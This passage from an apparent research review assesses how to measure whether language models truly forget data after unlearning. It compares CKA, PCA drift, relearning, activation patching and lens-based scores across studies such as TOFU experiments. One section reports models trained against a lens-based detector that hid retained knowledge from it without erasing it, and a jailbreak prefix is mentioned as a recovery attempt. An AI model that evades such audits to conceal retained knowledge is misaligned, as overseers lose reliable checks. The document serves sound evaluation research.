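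Xu and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the number of unlearning requests. This number ranged from one to 100, with each request applied to the model that the previous one had produced. After unlearning, they briefly fine-tuned each model on a dataset no larger than the forget set, usually the forget set itself. They then compared the activations of the original, unlearned and relearned models layer by layer.

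Unlearning outcomes can be sorted into four regimes by whether the forgetting is catastrophic and whether it is reversible. Forgetting is catastrophic if accuracy falls sharply on the retain set as well as the forget set. It is reversible if relearning brings forget accuracy almost back to its original level.

| | Retain accuracy holds up | Retain accuracy collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning restores forget accuracy | Reversible, non-catastrophic | Reversible, catastrophic |
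| Relearning does not restore it | Irreversible, non-catastrophic | Irreversible, catastrophic |

Xu and colleagues regard irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting as the ideal. They set no exact thresholds between the regimes.

### One request and a hundred

After a single unlearning request, gradient ascent left Yi-6B's activations nearly unchanged. CKA and PCA similarity with the original model were both close to 1 at every layer. PCA similarity compares the main direction of variation in the activations. At the lowest learning rate, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 65.4 per cent. Relearning restored it to about 77 per cent for two of the other methods, random labels and gradient ascent with the penalty.

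Xu and colleagues class these results as reversible and non-catastrophic. That is a lenient description of plain gradient ascent, which lowered the model's score by 13.5 points on the forget set and by almost as much, 11.5 points, on the retain set.

A hundred requests did much more damage. The table shows the results for plain gradient ascent on Yi-6B. The last column gives the mean PCA distance on the forget set, which is how far the average activation has moved from the original model's along its two main directions of variation.

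| Learning rate | Stage | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | PCA distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Original | 78.9% | 65.5% | 0 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Unlearned | 16.8% | 14.4% | 9.6 |
| | Relearned | 80.8% | 65.2% | 2.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Unlearned | 9.1% | 6.2% | 11.5 |
| | Relearned | 80.0% | 65.0% | 1.4 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Unlearned | 0.0% | 0.0% | 133.2 |
| | Relearned | 2.1% | 1.8% | 104.6 |

The unlearned models in the last two groups have similarly low accuracy, but relearning fully restores one group and barely restores the other. The PCA distance distinguishes the two groups before relearning. At the highest learning rate, CKA also fell close to zero in most layers and stayed there after relearning.

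The distances are averages over four random seeds, each with the requests in a different order. They vary a good deal, but the 95 per cent interval at the highest rate (60 to 206) lies entirely above the one at the middle rate (2 to 21). Comparisons between methods are less reliable, because Xu and colleagues report these runs in two places and some of the figures for methods other than gradient ascent differ.

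Xu and colleagues explain the difference by treating unlearning as a small change to every layer's weights. In a network of two linear layers, changing the weights W₁ and W₂ by E₁ and E₂ gives

(W₂ + E₂)(W₁ + E₁)x = W₂W₁x + E₂W₁x + W₂E₁x + E₂E₁x

The two middle terms are the separate effects of the two changes, and the last is their combined effect. The separate effects make up most of the total when the changes are small, but the combined effects outweigh them as the changes grow, especially in a deep network. For example, if each of 32 layers multiplies its input by 1, raising every multiplier by 1 per cent increases the output by 37 per cent, and the separate effects account for 32 percentage points of that. Raising every multiplier by 10 per cent multiplies the output by about 21, and the separate effects account for only a sixth of the increase.

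This makes it plausible that a modest change could ruin a model's answers while leaving most of its activations recoverable, particularly if the change is near the output. It does not prove that a larger change is irreversible, because the argument does not cover what further training can repair.

### How well drift predicts recovery

Xu and colleagues also ran 100 requests on other models. Their results show that a given PCA distance has no fixed meaning.

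| Model and method | Learning rate | PCA distance after unlearning | Forget accuracy after unlearning | Forget accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 | 20.6% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 | 0.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 40.4 | 48.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, NPO | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49.5 | 30.1% | 45.2% |

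The Llama model treated with NPO drifted half as far as the one treated with gradient ascent, yet it recovered much less. The Qwen model in the third row drifted about 16 times as far as the Llama model in the second and recovered about as well. Xu and colleagues limit their claim that drift predicts recovery to a fixed relearning protocol, but these figures suggest that it should also be limited to comparisons within one model and one method. Within each of the four combinations of model and method, the highest of three learning rates produced both the most drift and by far the worst recovery.

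The one candidate found for the ideal regime combines gradient ascent and retain-set training with WAGLE, which restricts the updates to the most influential weights. After 50 requests at the higher of two learning rates, Yi-6B's forget accuracy was 27.8 per cent, and relearning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5 per cent. The PCA distance was 26.0 on the forget set and 8.4 on the retain set, so the change was fairly well targeted.

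But retain accuracy also fell by 14 points, and the relearning used none of the forgotten text. In the main experiments, relearning on a tenth of the forget set restored most of the lost accuracy. Xu and colleagues therefore call this forgetting only "seemingly irreversible".

### The missing baseline

Xu and colleagues define the goal of unlearning as a model close to one trained only on the retain set, but they compare the unlearned models' activations only with those of the original model. Their measurements therefore show how much unlearning changed each model's activations. Yong and colleagues distinguish the size of such a change from whether it is consistent with forgetting.

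The retain model's score matters most for interpreting the CKA scores near 1, because without it a high CKA cannot show that the knowledge remains. On TOFU, the retain model starts from the same base as the original and trains on 90 to 99 per cent of the same questions, so its activations might also have a CKA near 1 with the original's.

Xu and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on TOFU, but without a retain model. The mean PCA distance was 0.5 at the lowest learning rate and 12.0 at the highest, much less than on the abstracts and code. They attribute this to TOFU's small size and short, similar entries. If so, leaving some of those entries out of fine-tuning would probably also change the activations little, so the retain model would be close to the original.

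Another reason to expect this comes from *Unmerge* (2026), which proposes removing a forget set by editing the weights directly. In one experiment on TOFU, simple probes found directions in the activations that distinguish the removed authors or clusters of related tokens. These directions accounted for only 1 to 8 per cent of the variance in forget-set token activations.

CKA gives most weight to directions with high variance, so removing the small author-specific directions would barely change it. Suppose 8 per cent of the variance is spread evenly over 20 directions, one for each removed author, and the other 92 per cent is spread evenly over ten more. Deleting all 20 author directions would still leave a CKA of about 0.998 with the original activations. Removing the real author directions damaged retained knowledge before forgetting was complete, so they do not hold everything the model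 knows about the authors. Still, the example shows that a model could lose a lot of author-specific information with almost no effect on CKA.

For Yi-6B, the right reference would be a model pretrained without the abstracts and code. If that model started from different random weights, the different start alone might put its CKA with the original well below 1. The baseline would then need at least two such models to separate the effect of the missing text from that of the random start.

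*Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* reports the similarity between original and retrained models for image classifiers. No one appears to have published the corresponding CKA for TOFU or MUSE, two unlearning benchmarks that have retrained models. *Position* (2026), a paper about overuse of the term "machine unlearning", argues that any claim to have unlearned something should name a reference model trained without the data, or the best available substitute. By this standard, an unlearned model should keep the abilities that the reference has, and any ability that the reference lacks is a trace of the forgotten data.

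Researchers in the field commonly believe that hidden knowledge survives unlearning. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing methods suppress sensitive outputs while the hidden activations keep the knowledge. Some of the evidence is more specific than CKA. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) used RWKU, a benchmark for removing knowledge of famous real people, and estimated how many target-related words the activations still encoded. Methods based on gradient ascent left this "attribute rate" virtually unchanged.

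That result is stronger evidence of retained knowledge than a high CKA because it concerns the content of the activations. But it again compares the unlearned model with the original model. A model that had never read about a person might still associate some of the right words with a question about them. Comparing its attribute rate with the unlearned model's would show how much of the unlearned model's rate comes from the forgotten text.

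### What relearning adds

The relearning experiments are better evidence that knowledge survived, especially those that used no forgotten text. Xu and colleagues took a Yi-6B model whose forget accuracy had fallen to zero after 100 requests and fine-tuned it on three kinds of data. The table shows its forget accuracy afterwards, with the amount of data given as a percentage of the forget set's size.

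| Amount of data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Relearning on the forget set is ambiguous evidence that an unlearned model retained the information, because a model that had never seen the forget set could also learn it from this training. Irreversible forgetting is therefore an odd ideal if the aim is to imitate such a model, since being unable to learn the material even when trained on it is a sign of damage rather than ignorance.

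Forget accuracy rose from zero to 65.7 per cent with unrelated text and to 75.9 per cent with retain-set text, compared with 78.9 per cent originally. Unrelated text does not contain the forgotten abstracts and code, so whatever it restored must already have been in the weights in some form. The collapse had therefore not erased most of what the model used to predict these documents.

Much of that may have been general ability, however. Accuracy on abstracts and code presumably means the share of tokens the model predicts correctly, and a competent model can predict many tokens in a document it has never seen. The original Yi-6B scored 65.5 per cent on the retain set. If a model pretrained without the forget set would score 65 per cent on that set, the recovery with unrelated text could consist entirely of grammar, common phrases and programming syntax. If it would score 50 per cent, some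 of the recovery must have come from the forgotten documents. Measuring how much specific knowledge survived relearning therefore also requires a comparison with a never-exposed model.

The same problem affects the mathematics experiments. After six unlearning requests with gradient ascent at the lowest learning rate, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 80.1 per cent to zero. Relearning raised it to 83.2 per cent. A model trained on everything except the forgotten problems could presumably still do school mathematics, so relearning mainly restored an ability that unlearning should not have removed.

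Xu and colleagues also tried to restore the collapsed Yi-6B model without retraining it. They rounded its weights to four bits, gave it five examples from the forget set in the prompt, paraphrased the inputs and added a jailbreak prefix. Forget accuracy never exceeded 0.03 per cent. The PCA distance stayed between 29 and 32, and only relearning reduced it, to about 1. Prompting a collapsed model in different ways therefore reveals little about what training could recover.

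### Does the unlearned model return to its base?

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, used the model before fine-tuning, which had never seen the forgotten data, as their reference. They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on the invented authors. They then trained the models to prefer an "I don't know" answer to questions about two of the 200 authors. When fine-tuning, unlearning and testing were all in English, Qwen's score on those questions fell from 93 to about 3 out of 100.

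For each question, they took the activation vector at the last token of the prompt, scaled it to length 1 and measured its distance from the corresponding vector in another version of the model. The unlearned model was about as far from the base model as the fine-tuned model was. They present this result as a heatmap, without exact figures. In two-dimensional maps of the activations for English questions, the fine-tuned and unlearned models often shared a cluster, while the base model formed a separate one.

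Unlearning did not return the model to its earlier state. Xiang and colleagues had expected successful unlearning to bring the model close to that state, and they treat the remaining distance as support for the view that the knowledge was suppressed or reorganised.

But the task was to remove only two of the 200 authors, so a retain model should be far from the base as well. In a simplified picture, let one coordinate stand for everything the model learned about the other 198 authors and a second for what it learned about the removed two:

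| Model | Position | Distance from base |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on all authors | (10, 1) | 10.05 |
| Retain | (10, 0) | 10 |

Perfect unlearning would reduce the distance from the base model by only 0.5 per cent, which is too small to see on a heatmap. The comparison rules out a full return to the base model, but that would have been a failure anyway.

Xiang and colleagues' steering experiment is better evidence that knowledge remained. They had the fine-tuned model unlearn a different set of authors and recorded the average change in its activations at each layer. They then subtracted this change from the activations of the model that had unlearned the original two authors. This recovered about 50 per cent of the lost performance in Qwen and 90 per cent in Gemma. Random vectors of the same size recovered much less.

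The subtracted vectors came from questions about other authors, so they are unlikely to have contained the missing answers, which must have come mainly from the unlearned model. The figures are upper estimates because Xiang and colleagues chose the steering strength by testing it on the forgotten questions. Steering a retain model the same way would show how many recovered answers were lucky guesses.

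### A comparison with models trained on the retain set

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, include a reference model fine-tuned only on the retain set. They studied three models in the LLaVA family, which combine a language model with an image encoder. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned the original model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about pictures, and the reference model on the same questions without the 100 in the forget set. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices (here about 0.1 per cent of the parameters) and leaves the other weights unchanged.

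They then applied six unlearning methods at three learning rates, which gave 234 unlearned models. For each forget-set question, they averaged the activations over all token positions in the language model's second-to-last layer and measured the distance to the reference model's average. They also measured how close each model's accuracy on the forget and retain sets was to the reference model's. The original models answered 95 to 100 per cent of the forget-set questions correctly and the reference models 77 to 82 per cent, so the target was a modest drop in accuracy.

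Retain accuracy fell below 70 per cent in 64 of the unlearned models. Khan and colleagues call the other 170 healthy. They compared these with a reference model that never trained on the forgotten questions. In accuracy, 132 of the healthy models were closer to the reference than the original model was, but in activations, 159 were farther from it. Most of the healthy models therefore behaved more like the reference than the original model did, even though their activations were less like it.

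This is less surprising than it sounds. Let r be the change in an activation vector from the original model to the reference, and u the change from the original to the unlearned model. The unlearned model is closer to the reference than the original is only if

‖u − r‖² < ‖r‖²

Expanding the left side and cancelling ‖r‖² gives

cos(u, r) > ‖u‖ / (2‖r‖)

If unlearning moves the activations as far as retraining would, it brings them closer to the reference model's only if the two directions are less than 60 degrees apart. If it moves them more than twice as far, no direction will bring them closer. Two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a method that does not target the reference model will usually move the activations away from it. The original model is already close to the reference because both were trained on the same 900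 retained questions from the same starting point, so leaving it unchanged is a hard baseline to beat.

The original and the reference also share a random seed, and Khan and colleagues trained only one reference for each combination of model and benchmark. A second reference with a different seed might be farther from the first than the original is. If so, many of the 159 models could lie within the normal range for models trained only on the retain set. Yong and colleagues made this kind of check with ten retrained image classifiers.

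Khan and colleagues also found that activation distance and accuracy often rank unlearned models differently. Across all 234 models, those closer to the reference in accuracy also tended to be closer in activations, mainly because of the difference between healthy and collapsed models. This association disappeared among the healthy models, where lower forget accuracy usually meant a closer match to the reference in accuracy but a greater distance in activations.

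### Measuring the baseline

*Lost but not erased* (2026) studies ordinary forgetting in speech models, but its design would also suit studies of unlearning. It tests whether models trained on one language and then another keep traces of the first. For each model, it computes the similarity between every pair of 500 recordings in the first language, then correlates these similarities with those from another model. The upper limit is the correlation between models trained on the same language. The baseline is the correlation between a model trained only on the first language and one never trained on it. Only similarity above this baseline counts as a trace.

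The basic comparison for TOFU would require no training. *Unmerge* used publicly released versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one fine-tuned on all 200 authors and the other on the 180 left after removing 10 per cent. Running the 400 forgotten questions through both would give the missing CKA between original and retain models. The calculation should use debiased CKA because there are so few questions. Training a few more retain models with different seeds would show how much the score varies by chance.

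## Does similarity to a never-exposed model show that knowledge is gone?

On TOFU, CKA with a retain model is a poor indicator of whether a model knows the forgotten facts. Lee and colleagues tested 20 measures on 60 models with known training data, and CKA was the worst at separating the models that had learned the facts from those that had not. The best was their own Unlearning Depth Score, which moves activations from one model into another and checks whether the second model can still give the answer, rather than measuring similarity.

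### The Unlearning Depth Score

The score relies on activation patching. A researcher runs two models on the same text, replaces some of one model's activations with the other's, and lets the rest of the computation continue. If the output changes, the replaced activations mattered. This makes patching a causal test, while CKA is observational because it compares activations without changing the computation.

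Lee and colleagues first use a language model to split each correct TOFU answer into an opening and the fact itself. In "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa", only the name counts. The models then read the question and the whole correct answer in one pass, so none of them has to write anything. At each position just before a token of the fact, the original model gives that token some probability. The score measures how patching changes it:

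1. Take the retain model's activations at one layer, at the positions that predict the fact, and put them into the original model at the same layer and positions. The original model's later layers finish the computation.
2. Record how far the log-probability of the fact falls. If the fact has T tokens, and sₜ and sₜ′ are the log-probabilities of token t before and after patching layer l, the drop is D_ret(l) = (1/T) · Σ (sₜ − sₜ′).
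3. Repeat for every layer, and keep only the layers where the drop is more than 0.05. At the others, the retain model's activations serve about as well as the original's own.
4. Do the same with the unlearned model's activations to get D_unl(l).
5. Divide, and limit the result to between 0 and 1: r(l) = D_unl(l) / D_ret(l).
6. Average the ratios, giving more weight to layers where the retain model's activations caused a larger drop:

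score = Σ D_ret(l) · r(l) / Σ D_ret(l)

The model's overall score is the average over all questions. A score of 1 means the unlearned model's activations hinder the original model at least as much as the retain model's do. A score of 0 means the original model can answer as well as before.

Take a model with three layers:

| Layer | Drop with retain model's activations | Drop with unlearned model's activations | Ratio |
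|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Not counted |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.6 |

The score is (0.50 × 0.2 + 1.50 × 0.6) / (0.50 + 1.50) = 0.5, so by this measure unlearning has removed half of what distinguishes the original model from the retain model. If the unlearned model's drop at layer 3 were 1.50, the ratio there would be 1 and the score would be 0.8. If the drop were 4.00, the score would still be 0.8 because step 5 caps the ratio at 1.

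In Llama-3.2-1B, an average of about 11 of the 16 layers pass the threshold for each question. Lee and colleagues leave out the six of the 400 questions for which no layer passes.

### Sixty models with known training data

The 60 models follow a design from *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared collection of software and models for unlearning research. All are versions of Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on TOFU, and the forget set is the 400 TOFU questions about 20 of the authors.

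Thirty of the models learned the forget-set facts from the original answers, from paraphrased answers or from biographies. The other 30 trained without those facts, either on the retain set alone or on the retain set plus wrong answers to the forget-set questions or biographies of celebrities. Dorna and colleagues also varied the learning rate and the length of training, so that a measure could not score well just by detecting one style of training.

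A good measure should give the two groups different scores. The AUC is the probability that the measure correctly orders a random pair of models, one from each group. Guessing gives 0.5. Of the 900 possible pairs, CKA ordered about 583 correctly (AUC 0.648), and the patching score ordered about 874 correctly (AUC 0.971).

Lee and colleagues also made 150 unlearned models with eight methods, to test whether each measure stays stable when someone alters the model. One alteration rounds the weights to four bits. The other is relearning, a single pass of training on the forget set. If the measure changes by Δᵤ for the unlearned model and by Δᵣ for the retain model after the same relearning, its stability is

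1 − |Δᵤ − Δᵣ| / (|Δᵤ| + |Δᵣ|)

This value is 1 if both change by the same amount, and 0 if only one changes or they change in opposite directions. The average includes only models that kept at least 80 per cent of their general performance and counted as unlearned under the measure.

| Measure | AUC | Stability under rounding | Stability under relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching score | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 |
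| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 |
| Best membership inference attack | 0.907 | 0.923 | 0.532 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 |
| Fisher information | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 |

The truth ratio compares the probabilities of true and false answers, and extraction strength measures how much of the answer a model must see before it can complete the rest. Fisher information measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes in its weights. The truth ratio and extraction strength use only outputs but separate the groups far better than CKA does, so examining a model's internals does not in itself make a metric better.

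The AUC figures are stronger evidence than the stability figures, because Lee and colleagues designed the winning score and also changed the stability formulas used to judge it. Dorna and colleagues' original formulas penalised a measure only when it showed knowledge returning, but the revised ones penalise movement in either direction. Lee and colleagues had good reason for the change, since rounding can make a model write worse without affecting what it knows.

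### Why CKA did so badly

Lee and colleagues argue that unlearning can change how activations are arranged without removing knowledge, so a model can become more like the retain model while keeping the facts. This explanation is plausible for the 150 unlearned models, but the AUC needs a broader one because none of the 60 models behind it had been through unlearning. Two models that never learned the facts can arrange their activations for the questions differently because one was trained at a higher learning rate or on text about celebrities.

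The shared base model and retain set probably make this worse, since even the original and the retain model are likely to have a CKA close to 1. Lee and colleagues did not use CKA directly, but rescaled it at each layer to measure progress from the original model towards the retain model:

(CKA(unlearned, retain) − CKA(original, retain)) / (1 − CKA(original, retain))

This score is also limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose the CKA between the original and retain models is 0.99. A model with a CKA of 0.995 to the retain model scores 0.5, and one with 0.985 scores 0. A never-exposed model could easily fall to 0.985 because of a different learning rate, and so get the same score as a model with every fact intact.

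The AUC of 0.648 therefore reflects CKA's performance when the forget set has little effect on the model as a whole. There is a larger effect for CKA to measure when the forget set strongly shaped the activations, as the airplane images did in Yong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers.

Lee and colleagues attribute CKA's instability under relearning to the shift in overall geometry that even brief training causes. The rescaling may also contribute. The retain model's score starts at the maximum of 1, because the model is identical to itself, and can only fall, while an unlearned model that starts at 0 can't score any lower. If only one of the two scores changes, the stability is 0 by definition. CKA's near-perfect stability under rounding would also be consistent with a score that stays at one end of its scale.

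### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, reads a model's intermediate activations as if they were its final ones. It takes the activation vector h at some layer, skips all the remaining layers, and applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix W directly:

token scores = W · norm(h)

If the answer's token gets a high score, the answer is already present at that layer in a form the output matrix can read.

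Lee and colleagues turned the logit lens into a measure almost identical to their patching score. It uses the same answer tokens, comparison with the retain model, threshold and kind of weighted average. Unlike patching, it skips the later layers.

Replacing CKA with the logit lens raises the AUC by 0.279, and replacing the logit lens with patching, which adds a causal step, raises it by another 0.044. Most of the improvement comes from testing for the answer instead of comparing activations in general.

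One of Lee and colleagues' examples shows the advantage of patching more clearly. The method was IdkDPO, which trains a model to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer, and the fact was that an author writes "historical fiction". The table shows the drops in log-probability at some layers.

| Layer | Lens: retain | Lens: unlearned | Lens: ratio | Patching: retain | Patching: unlearned | Patching: ratio |
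|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 11 | 1.25 | 2.06 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 13 | 0.93 | 2.47 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 15 (last) | 1.71 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 1.71 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

The overall score is 0.80 with the logit lens, which suggests the fact is mostly gone, and 0.21 with patching, which suggests it is mostly still there. Lee and colleagues conclude that unlearning distorted the activations so that the fixed output matrix could no longer decode them, although the original model's later layers still could. The two methods agree at the last layer because the logit lens has no later layers to skip there.

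A drop of about 0.44 at the last layer means that the unlearned model's final activations still give each token of the answer about 65 per cent of its original probability, compared with 18 per cent for the retain model's. Patching therefore gave the correct result for the middle layers, and the logit lens didn't. But this knowledge could also have been found without patching, from the unlearned model's own output probabilities.

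### Can a better lens do the same job?

Song, Liu and colleagues (*Measure, Don't Optimize*, 2026) also suspected that the logit lens might fail after unlearning, so they used a more elaborate version called the Jacobian lens. It multiplies a layer's activations by a single matrix, which approximates the skipped layers by the average effect that a small change at that layer has on a later one, and then applies the output matrix.

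Song and colleagues applied the lens to 398 public TOFU models from Dorna and colleagues' collection. They asked questions that referred to a forgotten author without giving the name, and counted how often part of the name appeared among the lens's top ten tokens at any of several middle and late layers. They excluded questions where the model's written answer revealed the name. Part of the name appeared more often than in the retain model in 85 per cent of the unlearned models, and significantly more often in 73 per cent. On a scale from 0 for the retain model to 1 for the original model, the median unlearned model scored 0.69.

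This agrees fairly well with patching. The rank correlation between the two scores across models was −0.72. It is negative because a high patching score means less knowledge remains. The two methods work very differently, so they are unlikely to share an error.

The agreement broke down when Song and colleagues trained models against the lens, adding a penalty to the unlearning objective whenever the lens could find the name. With the heaviest penalty, the lens score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, which would suggest better forgetting. But the patching score hardly changed, from 0.75 to 0.76, and the models recovered more of the forgotten facts after further training, so the penalty had made the knowledge harder for the lens to detect without removing it. Song and colleagues did not train models against the patching score, so the experiment does not show that patching would be any more reliable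 under the same kind of training.

### Partly exposed models and types of question

Lee and colleagues tested whether the score tracks how much a model has learned by applying it to models trained on different shares of the forget set. TOFU's smaller forget sets lie inside the largest one, which covers 20 authors. A model trained without 1 per cent of the data has therefore not seen 2 of those authors, and one trained without 5 per cent has not seen 10.

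| Authors the model never saw | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 (original) | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 2 of 20 | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 20 of 20 (retain) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The values in the first and last rows are fixed by construction, because they come from patching the original model into itself and comparing the retain model with itself. The middle rows are real evidence, and their values are close to the hoped-for 0.10 and 0.50.

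They also give a rough estimate of the score a never-exposed model should get when it is not the retain model itself. Suppose that facts a model never saw score u on average and facts it learned score k, with the same values in both middle rows. For the 1B models, 0.1u + 0.9k = 0.153 and 0.5u + 0.5k = 0.496, which gives u ≈ 0.92 and k ≈ 0.07. A perfectly unlearned model might therefore score about 0.92 instead of 1. The cut-off that best separates the two groups of 30 models is lower, at 0.77.

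The score is an average over separate questions, so breaking it down can also show which facts a method leaves in place. Lee and colleagues examined a model unlearned with IdkNLL, which trains the model to say "I don't know". The 21 yes-or-no questions had an average score of 0.624, while names, titles, biographical details and descriptions all scored below 0.05.

Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" works as a denial of a yes-or-no answer and so changes the model more deeply. A simpler explanation is the way they split the answers. For most questions, the score is measured after the model has processed an opening such as "The author's full name is", which is past the point where it would have answered "I don't know". A yes-or-no answer has no opening, so the score is measured exactly where the refusal would start.

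### Does a high score mean the facts stay forgotten?

Song and colleagues' relearning test provides some independent evidence about the patching score. They fine-tuned unlearned models on questions about some of the forgotten authors and then asked about others. The fine-tuning data did not contain the tested facts, so any that revived had probably survived in the weights. A fact counted as revived if the model's answer contained at least half as much of the correct wording as the original model's answer.

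| Unlearned models | Patching score | Revival rate |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, high-scoring | 0.99 | 0.0% |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training, high-scoring | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| IdkDPO | 0.81 | 2.0% |
| Trained against the lens, medium penalty | 0.78 | 34.7% |
| Trained against the lens, heavy penalty | 0.76 | 38.7% |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training, low-scoring | 0.34 | 80.0% |
| RMU, low-scoring | 0.17 | 69.5% |

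The highest and lowest scores fit the claim that the score measures remaining knowledge, but scores in the middle are much less reliable. The IdkDPO models and the models with the medium penalty differ in score by only 0.03 and both pass the cut-off of 0.77, yet one group recovered almost none of the facts and the other recovered more than a third.

### Where does the answer come from?

A correct answer after patching does not prove that the patched activations contained the fact, because the original model, which receives them, already stores it. Patching replaces only the activations at the positions that predict the answer, so the original model's later layers can still attend to the question and retrieve the fact. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to patching into any model that may store the fact.

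They avoided the problem by patching in the opposite direction, from the original model into the retain model, using Llama-3.1-8B and TOFU's 5 per cent forget set. On its own, the retain model predicted 61 per cent of the answer tokens, presumably because many are ordinary words that follow from the sentence so far. With a single activation vector patched in from the original model, it predicted all of them. The retain model had never seen these facts, so the missing information must have come from that vector.

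Kim and colleagues found that an intermediate layer was enough for success, and that the depth of this layer varied widely from token to token. Success at the last layer would be unsurprising, because the vector there almost fully determines the output.

The first stage of the Unlearning Depth Score partly accounts for the original model supplying the answer itself. If the original model can do so whatever activations it receives at a layer, the retain model's activations cause no drop there, and the score excludes that layer. But an unlearned model's activations might contain only a clue, absent from the retain model's activations, that lets the original model complete the answer. The score would then be low even though the unlearned model could not produce the answer itself. Patching the unlearned model's activations into the retain model would be a stricter test, because the retain model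 could not fill in the missing fact. Kim and colleagues patched only the original model's activations into the retain model.

### Lacking an answer and resembling a model that never saw it

The comparison of the 20 measures tested how well they detect whether a model has learned certain answers. A score based on recovering those answers is well suited to this test. CKA compares the activations as a whole, without identifying which part of them matters for the answer.

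Ten of the 30 models in the group without the knowledge had trained on wrong answers to the forget-set questions. These models lack the facts but differ from models that never saw the questions. If CKA scored them as dissimilar to the retain model, it measured resemblance correctly, but the result counted against it. A test of resemblance would need different groups, such as several retain models with different random seeds in one and models that had seen the forgotten authors in some form, with or without the correct answers, in the other.

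The patching score would have trouble distinguishing an unlearned model from one never trained on the forgotten data. Suppose unlearning adds a shift to the activations for forget-set questions, like the vector in Yong and colleagues' proof, and the later layers ignore it. Patching that shift into the original model would not change the probability of the answer, so the score would not detect it. But the shift would still identify those questions as forgotten, and a model never trained on them would not have it.

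In Lee and colleagues' results, losing knowledge and resembling a model that never had it did not always go together. They selected one version of each unlearning method by its outputs and compared its membership inference results with the retain model's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The selected version of UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the score of the correct token, got 0.87 for patching but only 0.09 for membership inference. It had lost most of the knowledge by the patching test, but its membership inference results were very different from those of a model that never had it. The selected version of NPO showed the opposite pattern, with 0.62 for patching and 0.88 for membership inference.

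Similar outputs don't guarantee forgetting either, if the test uses the wrong inputs. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught small language models invented facts, applied several unlearning methods, and compared the results with a model retrained without those facts. Some unlearned models matched the retrained model well on the wordings used in training. But on new paraphrases, the forgotten answers were still about 17 times as probable as they would be for a model that never learned them. This gap, 2.82 on the log scale, was about three times the difference Yang and Yeung treat as normal between two retrainings.

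### Limits of patching

Lee and colleagues tested the Unlearning Depth Score only on TOFU, where most answers contain a short, easily isolated fact. They leave open how to apply it to long answers or multi-step reasoning. Knowledge of how to make a biological weapon, for example, would rarely fit in a few tokens after a predictable opening.

Capping the score at 1 also hides excessive removal. If RMU pushes the activations far enough towards its random target, the original model's later layers can no longer use them. The probability of the answer then falls further than it does with the retain model's activations, but the score is still 1. A badly damaged unlearned model can get the same score as one that matches the retain model exactly, so Lee and colleagues recommend checking general performance as well.

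Patching also requires the models to come from the same starting model, because the original model can use another model's activations only if each entry means roughly the same thing in both. This is a reasonable assumption for TOFU, where the original, unlearned and retain models all come from the same pretrained Llama. But networks trained from different random weights carry the same information in different entries, so the original model could not use the patched activations. The probability of the answer would collapse, and a model that had kept all of the knowledge would be scored as having forgotten it.

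CKA can compare image classifiers retrained from scratch because it does not match individual entries of their activations. Direct patching would usually fail on such models, and it would probably also fail between the language models that O'Brien and colleagues pretrained separately. A researcher could first fit a map that translates one model's activations into the other's, but would then have to show that the map had not itself learned the answers.

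## How does the choice of layer change the answer?

Two models can be nearly identical in one layer and quite different in another. Yong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, including 5,000 pictures of airplanes. On airplane pictures, its CKA with a model retrained without them was about 0.9 in each of the first three stages. At the penultimate layer, its average CKA with retrained models was only 0.58. Looking only at the first three stages could therefore suggest that the original model already resembled one that had never seen an airplane.

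### Early and late layers of an image classifier

The early stages hardly distinguished the unlearned models either, except those produced by Boundary Shrink and UNSIR, which damage the network so badly that its activations start to collapse before the last stage. The other methods separated clearly only at the penultimate layer, where the gap between the original and a retrained model is 0.22. At a layer where the original model already scores 0.9, even perfect unlearning can add no more than 0.1.

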